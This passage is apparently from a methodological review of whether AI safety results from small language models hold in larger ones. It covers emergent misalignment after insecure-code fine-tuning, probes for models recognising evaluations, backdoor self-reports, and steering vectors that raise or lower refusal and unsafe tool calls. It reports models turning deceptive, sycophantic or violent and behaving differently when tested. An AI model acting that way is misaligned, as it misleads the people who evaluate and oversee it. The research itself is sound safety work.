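Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. Other researchers have since produced the effect in several model families by fine-tuning on bad advice and other data.

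In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the fine-tuning with a second random seed. The copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure copy's average rating fell below the secure copy's, with an asterisk marking statistically significant gaps.

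| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.7 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, had no significant gap for either seed. The correlation between model size and the gap was 0.67 with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein note that only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect with both seeds, and they suggest that there is a capacity threshold.

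The averages are weaker evidence for a threshold at that size. Llama 3.1 70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3 235B, but its two runs differed more, and the first was not statistically significant. A laboratory that ran only the first seed would have counted Llama as unaffected. The ranking by size also depends on how one counts parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein used total parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about half as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 70B.

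Part of the trend across models could also come from differences in learning rate rather than size. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the weights, separately for each model. When they greatly reduced it for GPT-4o, the gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, although the model still learned 98% of the coding task.

All 12 models, including the small ones, became significantly less aligned after training on reckless medical advice. The effect's correlation with model size rose to 0.90. However, some of this effect may be ordinary learning of the training task, because bad medical advice is close in subject to test questions about harm and safety.

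Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to exclude such direct learning. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They dropped every test question on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at a rate of $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the score is

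$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

This measure divides the increase in the misbehaviour rate after fine-tuning by the largest increase possible. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives 0.50, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 gives 0.22. The adjustment matters because the models already behaved deceptively in 46% to 70% of the relevant answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
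| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and score is −0.12, so there is no sign that scores rise with model size. Within Gemma 3, tripling the size made almost no difference, and Qwen3 32B scored slightly lower than Qwen3 8B. Ministral had the highest score, but fine-tuning also lowered its results on tests of general ability by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from a loss of general ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much the order would change in a second run.

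The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Most of the increase in emergent misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code comes from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. Together, the studies show that emergent misalignment can occur in a 4B model, but the evidence that it gets stronger at several hundred billion parameters comes from very few models.

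### Awareness of being evaluated: no common trend

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. Researchers look for this ability by training a probe on a model's activations and measuring the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random everyday prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that the distance of the best probe's score from 0.5 grows with model size according to a power law, across models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They proposed using the law to forecast evaluation awareness in future models. They left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous, which they attributed to possible contamination (test data seen in training). Their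 appendix shows that Qwen does not follow the trend. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the only remaining family with more than two sizes, was also an outlier. Because the analysis excluded a family that does not fit, the law describes the families that fit it rather than open models in general.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 400 test items with more sizes per family and found no steady growth with model size. Manek also checked for memorisation by giving the models the first 60% of a question, and none, including Qwen, came close to reproducing the rest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used different prompts and two further measures. The first was a language model's rating, from 0 to 3, of how clearly a tested model's answer indicated that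 it knew it was being tested. The second was how far this rating rose when they steered the tested models along the probe's direction.

| Measure | Models, from small to large | Results | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe's AUROC | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | Shrank |
| Best probe's AUROC | Qwen 2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | Uneven |
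| Accuracy when asked whether a prompt is a test | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 77%, 61%, 51% | Shrank |
| Answers with a rating above 0 | Qwen3: 8B, 32B | 5.4%, 5.3% | Stayed |
| Answers with a rating above 0 | Olmo 3: 7B, 32B | 3.2%, 6.1% | Grew |
| Largest rise in rating from steering | Olmo 3: 7B, 32B | 0.7, 0.2 | Shrank |

The larger Olmo 3 model showed more signs of evaluation awareness without steering than the smaller one, but it responded less to steering. Heidari and colleagues scaled each steering vector to the typical length of the activations, so differences in steering strength are unlikely to explain the weaker response. In these two models, whether "evaluation awareness" appears to grow with size therefore depends on whether it is measured by unsteered behavior or by response to steering.

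The AUROC also does not show whether the probes detect recognition of a test. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer moved from about 96% of the depth in the 1.5B and 3B models to 2% or 3% in the 14B and 32B. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise the general context of a prompt earlier. However, the best position in the 14B model is, by Manek's numbering, the input to the first of its 48 layers, before attention has combined information across tokens. A probe there can respond only to which tokens a prompt contains, so it may be separating the two groups of prompts by their vocabulary.

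The lowest scores may be partly due to chance, because Manek picked the best layer using the same prompts that gave the final AUROC. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.03. If their errors were independent, the best of 46 useless probes, one per layer, would score about 0.56, not far below Gemma 2 27B's 0.59.

### Why a null result in a small model is hard to read

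Some behaviours need abilities that a small model lacks. A model cannot exploit a flaw in a test if it cannot find the flaw, whatever it would do otherwise. Researchers call this a floor effect: the measured rate is stuck near zero and reveals almost nothing about the model's tendencies. Suppose $c$ is the share of trials on which the model is able to carry out the behaviour, and $d$ is the share of those trials on which it does so. The observed rate is then

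$$p=c\times d$$

| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do it ($c$) | 2% | 90% |
| Does it when able ($d$) | 50% | 30% |
| Observed rate ($p$) | 1% | 27% |

The larger model has a weaker tendency towards the behaviour but shows it 27 times as often. An experimenter who ran 100 trials on the small model would have a 37% chance of seeing no cases, and might then conclude that the behaviour requires a different kind of training when it only requires more ability.

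Llama 3.2 1B did poorly on one behavioural test partly because it had difficulty following the instruction. Manek asked the model to label each prompt with one word, "evaluation" or "deployment". It gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, and 51% of those answers were correct. That test alone would have suggested that the model had no information separating the two groups of prompts, but its best probe had an AUROC of 0.87, the highest of Manek's 11 models.

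A failed replication in Gemma 3 12B shows that a null result can have many explanations. Betley and colleagues had trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe themselves as risk-taking, although no training example had asked for a self-description. They also trained models to take risks only after a trigger, and these models could to some extent report that they had a backdoor. In an interim study, other researchers tried both experiments on Gemma, fine-tuning it on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option. They replicated the first finding, that the model's reports about its attitude to risk matched its training. Adding a single trained steering vector at layer 22 was enough to produce the risky or safe choices.

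The backdoor finding did not replicate. Gemma learned to take risks only after the trigger, but when asked, it reported having a backdoor less often than both the model without this training and a control model whose training data contained the trigger with no link to risk. The researchers considered whether the original result was due to chance, Gemma was too small for this kind of self-awareness, or their own code had an error.

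They then copied the original training set-up more closely. This time the control model reported a backdoor less often, as in the original, but the untrained model reported one as often as the backdoored model. They took this to rule out the coding error as an explanation, but could not tell whether chance or model size was responsible. The second attempt is also hard to interpret because Gemma learned the backdoor much less reliably in it, and a model cannot be expected to report behavior it has barely learned. With only ten questions about backdoors, either attempt could also have missed a modest effect.

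To tell whether size or chance explains the result, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment in GPT-4o, the original model, and in a larger Gemma trained in the same way. Chance would be the more likely explanation if the effect did not appear in GPT-4o. Size would be more likely if the effect appeared in both models.

Null results in larger models can be just as ambiguous. Domingues and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in Qwen3.8 27B, but its general ability, coherence and refusal rate barely changed either. They suspect their fine-tuning method, which altered attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism to combine information between tokens, and the method left that mechanism untouched. If the fine-tuning changed little in the model, the null result doesn't show that the model resists misalignment.

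The choice of questions can also hide an effect. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, but the larger test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination in the same models. Stopping training too early can hide an effect as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the most strongly affected open model, with 671 billion parameters, had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later.

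### Steering large and commercial models

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) more recently tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that sometimes corrected itself while McKenzie and colleagues steered it. It first compared how six large models from different developers responded to pressure in the prompt, such as an instruction to leave ethical concerns out of the reasoning. Four of the six models have closed weights.

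The six models responded so differently that a result from any one of them would have been a poor guide to the rest. When a prompt asked for the reasoning behind an answer, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, and none of the other five did this. When told to suppress ethical concerns, Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused in 25 of 100 cases and GPT-5 in 21, while the other four did so once in 400 cases combined.

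Without added pressure, Llama had responded to 42 of 100 mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting an unkind message, with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali then used half of the requests to compute the average difference in activations between the two kinds of response at layer 40 of 80, and kept the other half for testing. The residual stream's typical length at that layer was 12.1, so adding a vector of length one with a coefficient of 12 gives a relative dose of about 1.

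| Coefficient | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate of clarifying questions rose steadily with the coefficient, and the text stayed fluent at the extremes. Jalal-Kamali also removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer. For each half of the requests, the direction was computed from the other half. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction left the rate almost unchanged.

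This is good evidence that one direction can control a behaviour in a 70B model. The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, though, because removing a random direction from a stream 8,192 numbers wide barely changes it. Jalal-Kamali did not add random vectors at the strengths used in the sweep, where a relative dose near 1 could have had effects whatever its direction. The test also used only one layer.

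The result provides little evidence about the other five models. Claude Opus 4.7 asked clarifying questions on 60 of the same 100 requests, so it would be the obvious model for a retest, but only Anthropic can run one. The remaining four models each asked clarifying questions on at most 5 requests, so an experimenter would have little of this behaviour to reduce.

Developers can steer their own commercial models, as Anthropic did with emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers can't repeat such an experiment at another layer or with random vectors of the same length, and they can calculate the relative dose only if the company publishes the stream's length. They also can't see how many vectors the company tried before it chose one, or confirm that customers use the version it tested. Jalal-Kamali could check this last point for Llama. On 48 of 50 requests, the downloaded weights gave the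 same kind of answer as the hosted service that had supplied the original answers.

Outsiders can still test how a commercial model behaves, but the model's awareness of being evaluated can also interfere with those tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In their own experiments on open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, at least 93.9% of the answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated.

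## Shared internal structure and direct transfer between models

Some researchers apply part of a small model's result directly to a larger model instead of repeating the whole experiment. They translate a steering vector from one model's residual stream into another's, or use a measurement on the small model to predict how the large one will respond. Either approach can work only if the two models represent the same things in related ways.

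### Why models might share internal structure

The universality hypothesis is that neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being written in French. Olah and colleagues wrote in a 2020 article, which Trott quotes, that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for the same entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

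Induction heads are among the best evidence for the hypothesis. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat whatever followed it. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, usually at similar relative depths, and they form at similar points in training. But repeating earlier patterns helps predict almost any text, so induction heads provide little evidence about behaviours that developers add later.

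In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) doubt that all good models represent every feature the same way. They argue for the weaker claim that models trained on the same data share many features.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even if one learns from text and another from images, because all the data come from the same world. This prediction is mainly about large models resembling one another. A small model's representations may still differ from a large model's, so the hypothesis alone is a weak reason to use a small model as a stand-in for a large one.

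Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for shared structure in 23 base language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 English words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write that word. They then compared how these directions were arranged relative to one another in models from different families. Their similarity score, which is about 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for matching ones, averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 near the last layer.

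Within families, the score for similarity to models from other families rose with size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off, so a 1B model scored about as high as a 13B model. This is encouraging for research on small models, but it is not evidence that models keep converging at larger sizes.

Some of the agreement does not depend on what the layers have learned. The models' output projections scored 0.64 when compared on their own. When Murphy and Brostow kept these matrices but gave the layers random weights, the score was still 0.57. Statistics about which words occur together explained only a small part of the agreement, since removing their influence left a score of 0.72.

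Convergence also seems to depend on the training objective. Image classifiers that had never seen text partly matched the language models, but image models trained without labels did not, and the larger ones matched even less well. All of these comparisons concern single words or image classes, so they do not show whether two chat models represent refusal in the same way.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

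Trott distinguishes between describing an individual case and looking for general laws. A researcher who lists the attention heads that perform a task in GPT-2 has described that model. The list can't generalise, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. To claim that another model has the same mechanism, the researcher has to say in what respect the two correspond. Trott proposes five such respects, and the last column of the table applies them to a refusal vector.

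| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Example for a refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What they do | Adding it increases refusal in both models |
| Position | Where they are | It works best at the same fractional depth |
| Development | When they form in training | It starts to work after the same amount of training |
| Relation | How they interact with other parts | The same kinds of later heads respond to it |
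| Configuration | Their geometry | It points in a matching direction once the two spaces are aligned |

Two mechanisms strictly need to match only in function to count as doing the same thing. Raj's four chat models, for example, matched in function but not in position, since the best layers came much later in Qwen2.5 than in the others.

Trott tested position and development on a very simple mechanism, attention to the previous token. The test used nine random seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten English stories and calculated the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token:

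$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence, and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is head $h$'s attention from token $i$ to the previous token. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The curves for two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, and the curves for two different sizes averaged 0.95. The heads' appearance at the same step is better evidence of consistent timing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly.

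Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves of two models of different sizes also matched better when both models were larger. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, although the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

The layer at which the heads formed varied more. In the 14M model, the strongest heads formed at layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, a considerable difference in a model with six layers. Across model sizes, the heads were only loosely concentrated around the middle layers. If a mechanism this basic can form at different layers in two training runs of the same model, an experimenter should expect to search for the best steering layer again even in a model of the same size.

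The study can't establish much more than that about safety behaviours, which are likely to generalise less readily than the previous-token attention it tested. Attending to the previous token helps a model predict almost any text, so training pushes every model towards it. Refusal comes from later training, which none of these Pythia models had. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models' predictions depended on those heads.

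### Mapping a steering vector into another model

A steering vector from one model can't be used directly in a model of a different width, so researchers first learn a map between the two models' residual streams. The simplest method has four steps.

1. The experimenter runs both models on the same ordinary texts and records the residual stream at one layer in each.
2. A regression finds the matrix $M$ and the offset $b$ that best predict the receiving model's state from the source model's state:

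$$h_B\approx Mh_A+b$$

3. The experimenter builds a steering vector $v_A$ in the source model, for example with CAA.
4. The experimenter multiplies $v_A$ by $M$, rescales the result and adds it to the receiving model's residual stream.

The offset drops out because a steering vector is a difference between two states:

$$(Mh_A^{+}+b)-(Mh_A^{-}+b)=M(h_A^{+}-h_A^{-})=Mv_A$$

Suppose the source stream has two numbers and the receiving stream has three. The matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0, 0), and the offset is (5, 0, 0). The steering vector (2, 0) becomes (0, 2, 2). If the experimenter also added the offset, the result would be (5, 2, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.49 with the correct direction.

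In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (ICML 2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues applied transfer of this kind to safety. They tried to remove backdoors and to change whether models refuse harmful prompts. In a third task, fine-tuning had tied useful knowledge to a backdoor, so the intervention had to separate the two. They report that, in experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the transferred vectors changed the outputs as intended, including when transferred from smaller models to larger ones.

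Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, point out that Oozeer and colleagues mainly used an autoencoder, a network that can learn nonlinear relationships, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. They add that Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data that supplied the steering vectors. A flexible map trained on examples of the behaviour may learn how the two models' versions of it correspond, so its success is weaker evidence that the models already organise their representations alike.

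Bello and colleagues made the test stricter by fitting a linear map on ten million tokens of general text. They used it to transfer vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at layers of similar relative depth. They built the refusal vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, after searching both models for layers and steering strengths that worked. GPT-4.1 rated whether the steered answers to harmful prompts were harmless. The transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, in both directions.

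However, each point on their curves averages only 15 answers. With so few answers, two rates near 50% would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable, so the transferred vector could be considerably weaker without the test detecting it.

They also steered the 9B model on the multiple-choice tasks that Tan and colleagues used. For most tasks, the logit differences under the transferred vector correlated highly with those under the model's own vector. But this correlation would also be high if neither vector had any effect. At a coefficient of zero, both conditions are the same unsteered model, and the correlation is exactly 1. Comparing how far each vector shifted the logit difference would be more informative. Their formula also adds the offset to the transferred vector. If their code does the same, every transferred vector contains an extra component unrelated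 to the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues used the same pair of Gemma models to change the language of an answer. On average, a transferred vector made the model answer in the target language without being asked to, but it worked nearly as well as the model's own vector for some languages and hardly at all for others. Languages that were more common in the data tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

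In another test, Chen and colleagues ran text through the first layers of the 2B model, used a linear map to convert the resulting state into one the 9B model could use, and ran the 9B model's later layers on it. The combination had an average prediction loss of 3.28, worse than both the 2B model alone (2.52) and the 9B model alone (2.36). A similar combination of two GPT-2 models had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the smaller model's 3.07. Both linear maps failed to provide some of the information the larger model normally uses.

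A map from the 2B model's stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, to the 9B model's, which has 3,584, can also reach only a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space. If the larger model represents a behaviour entirely outside that part, no vector transferred from the smaller model can reach it. This matters most for behaviours that appear only in larger models.

### Predicting which concepts will respond

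Billa's per-layer diagnostic allows a simpler prediction, without a map or any steering in the small model. Billa calculated each concept pair's highest score in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then compared these scores with the effects of steering in larger models. The rank correlation was 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.88 for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores from Gemma 2 2B had correlations of 0.88 and 0.85 with steering effects in the same two models, respectively.

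With 24 pairs of concepts, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.93, so these four results are effectively equal. Using two models from the Qwen family gave no clear advantage. Tan and colleagues had found a similar shared order for behaviours such as corrigibility, but they had to steer both models to find it.

The shared order may come from the concepts more than from the models. Every model is trained on far more text about continents than about whether a number is odd or even, and may therefore represent continents in a way that is easier to steer. If so, a concept's frequency in ordinary text might predict steering as accurately as the small model does.

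The order carried over between the models, but the size of the effect did not. Steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, about four times as much as in Gemma 2 2B.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A shared representation may make a concept readable in another model without making it steerable. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used 12,800 neutral texts to fit linear maps both ways between each pair of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment.

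Probes need a different kind of transfer. A steering vector is a change of state, so it goes forward through the map. A probe $w_A$ assigns a score to a state, so the experimenter has to bring the receiving model's state back into the source model's space first:

$$w_A^{\top}\left(M_{B\to A}h_B+b\right)=\left(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A\right)^{\top}h_B+\text{constant}$$

The transferred probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. Sadeghi and Becker compared each transferred vector with the receiving model's own vector. They measured steering effects with the disturbance to neutral text held fixed, much as Luo and colleagues did.

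The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, they kept a smaller share than the corresponding probe. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question correctly, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors only 30% to 79%.

The difference is less certain than it looks from these figures. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance what would count as strong or weak transfer, and nine of the 12 cases fell in between. The receiving models' own probes had nearly perfect AUROCs, which makes small losses hard to see. On a measure without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than steering kept in nine cases. The maps also predicted the neutral texts better than the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the loss in steering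 may come from the maps. The 12 cases involve only three models, so they are not independent.

Even so, the result agrees with Billa's finding that a concept can be readable where steering has little effect. In each of the three models, steering with the best direction for a truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the average difference that CAA uses.

### Transferring unsafe tool use to larger models

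Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, transferred a safety-related direction between models that differed more in size. They studied models that can call software tools, for example to filter job candidates, and counted responses in which a model proposed a call that advanced a harmful request. They used 35 scenarios in five languages to find a direction associated with such calls, then used only harmless tool requests to learn a linear map. They chose the layer and the strength using separate scenarios and tested the result on 40 others.

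They pushed the models both towards and away from unsafe calls. The table shows how many percentage points the share of unsafe responses changed when they pushed each larger model towards unsafe calls.

| Source and receiving model | Vector from the smaller model | The larger model's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

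The transferred vector did far better than the model's own vector in Qwen and far worse in Llama. Part of the gap in Llama may arise because the selection procedure chose twice the strength for the model's own vector. Both Qwen models made very few unsafe calls. The responses used to choose the layer included two unsafe calls from the 9B model and four from the 27B, and each model's unsafe calls came from a single group of related scenarios. The choice of layer in both models is therefore based on very little evidence.

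The controls also limit what can be concluded from the Llama result. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, so the effect clearly depended on the direction used. But a direction built from permuted labels raised the rate in Llama 70B by 46.5 points, more than the transferred vector did. The map may therefore have transferred a direction that makes the model act on requests in general, rather than one specific to unsafe calls.

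Subtracting the transferred vector reduced unsafe calls by 7.7 points in Ministral 14B and 35.2 in Llama 70B. The Llama reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on which language model judged the responses. Accuracy on ordinary tool tasks changed by less than three points in every condition.

### Layer, dose and side effects

Bonás and colleagues reselected the layer and strength for each receiving model, and their choices show why copying the source model's settings would have been risky.

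| Models | Depth in source | Depth in receiver | Strength in source | Strength in receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 58% | 63% | 8 | 8 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 64% | 51% | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 84% | 99% | 4 | 4 |

The strengths are multiples of a scale calculated for each model, so the same strength can mean different vector lengths in different models. In Llama 70B, only one layer came after the one where the vector was added. That layer was chosen because a probe predicted unsafe calls best there, not because steering worked best there.

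For factual knowledge, too, the depth at which the score is highest differs between models. In Billa's results, the score for geography questions peaked at 81% of the depth in Llama 3.1 8B, 93% in Qwen2.5 7B and 100% in Gemma 2 2B. The relative dose also varies. Sadeghi and Becker used doses of about 0.10 in Llama and Qwen but 0.01 in Gemma, whose residual stream vectors are much longer at the layer they chose.

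Transfer therefore requires considerable access to the larger model. The experimenter needs its activations to fit the map and has to test steering on it to choose a strength. Transfer can spare the experimenter from collecting examples of the larger model showing the behaviour, which is useful when that model rarely misbehaves.

When a steering direction is transferred between models, its side effects carry over only in part. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and usually much more so than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Near the end of the receiving model, a transferred direction affected all words other than its target much as the model's own direction did, with a correlation of 0.72.

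The agreement was weaker when they steered each model with its own direction for the same word. The side effects in the two models then correlated at only about 0.45, or between 0.62 and 0.68 for directions built from activations. Side effects in a small model are therefore an unreliable guide to those in a larger one, even when steering reaches the intended word in both.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers built steering vectors in two models for ten traits, such as a fondness for an animal or an emotion. They then had each model write text under the influence of a trait and measured how much steering improved the prediction of that text. Steering helped more reliably when the same model had written the text than when the other model had. The researchers suggest that a steering vector contains components specific to its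 model, which also affect text unrelated to the trait. Two models' vectors for the same trait can then have similar effects on that trait but quite different effects on unrelated text.

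## Designing a study whose claim transfers

Bonás and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength separately for each model, and their results still differed greatly from one pair of models to the next. A researcher who wants to make a claim about several models should therefore decide on that claim before choosing the models, because further analysis of a single model can't make up for models left out of the study.

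| Claim | Least design that supports it |
|---|---|
| The effect exists | One model, steered and unsteered, with the settings chosen on separate questions |
| It is specific to this direction | The same, plus enough matched control vectors to reach the chosen significance level |
| It holds across a family | Three or four well-separated sizes, each with its own best layer and a comparable dose |
| It holds across families | Models from at least five families, with several sizes in at least two of them |
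| It will hold in a larger untested model | A trend in smaller models that correctly predicted a held-out larger one, plus a stated assumption that the trend continues |

If a result holds in every family tested, it takes at least five families for the 95% lower bound on the success rate to exceed half (with five, the bound is 55%). This calculation assumes that the families are independent draws, which is optimistic.

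### Choosing the models

No study can sample "language models" in general, so the researcher has to name a narrower population. "Open-weight chat models of 1 to 30 billion parameters released since 2024" is specific enough that someone else could list its members. The researcher can then sample from that list rather than only from models the lab already has. Trott notes that cognitive science has long over-represented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, which weakens its claims about people in general. Relying on a few popular Llama and Qwen models could bias steering research in the same way.

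The study should test three or four model sizes from each of at least two families. A trend with size found in only one family could be peculiar to that family, since Llama 2 and Pythia show opposite trends.

The spacing of the model sizes matters as much as their number. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. For example, four models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters span three doublings, while four of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion span six. If both sets scatter equally around the trend, the second halves the standard error of the fitted slope, which is the estimated change per doubling.

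If one of the models is distilled, the study also needs its teacher or a model of the same size that a developer trained directly. Small members of a family are sometimes distilled, as Gemma 2 9B is, so the researcher has to check each model's documentation. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a practical counterpart is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained for chat from the same base model.

### Fixing the settings and the scores

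A written rule for choosing the layer and dose should specify which fractional depths and relative doses the researcher will try, which score they will use to choose between them, how much loss of ability is acceptable, and what they will do if no setting qualifies. The researcher applies the rule in each model, using questions separate from the test questions, and then keeps the chosen layer and dose fixed.

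The search has to be thorough at every size, or it can create a false trend. Lourie and colleagues showed this for training settings. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters many times with randomly chosen settings and looked for a regular relation between size and prediction loss. They saw no relation with four settings per size and an imprecise one with 64. The relation predicted larger models accurately only with 256. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying the same few settings at every size would therefore have underrated the small models and exaggerated the benefit of size.

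Steering settings may behave differently. A simple check is to double the number of settings tried in the smallest and largest models and see whether the best result changes.

The models should also start from similar rates of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues did this by adjusting the training of their model organisms, then confirmed on fresh prompts that nearly all of them had rates within six percentage points of a reference model's. A researcher studying released models can adjust the prompts instead. For sycophancy, the researcher can write prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion mildly, firmly or insistently, then pick the wording that brings each model's unsteered rate closest to 50%. Because the wording then differs between models, the paper should also report results for one wording used on all of them.

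A separate check shows whether the model has the ability that the behaviour requires. A model may agree with a mistaken user because it doesn't know the answer. Asking the same question without the user's opinion identifies these cases.

A study should test written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, because in Raj's tests only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions in free text. The test questions should also cover subjects that weren't used to build the vector. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about natural language processing and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The answers moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but clearly so in only nine. In the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over to the other subject.

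Finally, the paper should report every model, including those that no setting could steer. Suppose the gains in five models are 0, 0, 10, 20 and 20 points. The average gain is 10 points, but it rises to about 17 if the researcher excludes the two models with no gain as unsuitable for steering.

### Predicting a larger model before testing it

The strongest evidence for a claim about larger models comes from a prediction that could have failed. The procedure has four steps.

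1. The researcher fits a trend to the results from the smaller models.
2. From that trend, the researcher calculates the expected effect in a larger model, with an interval.
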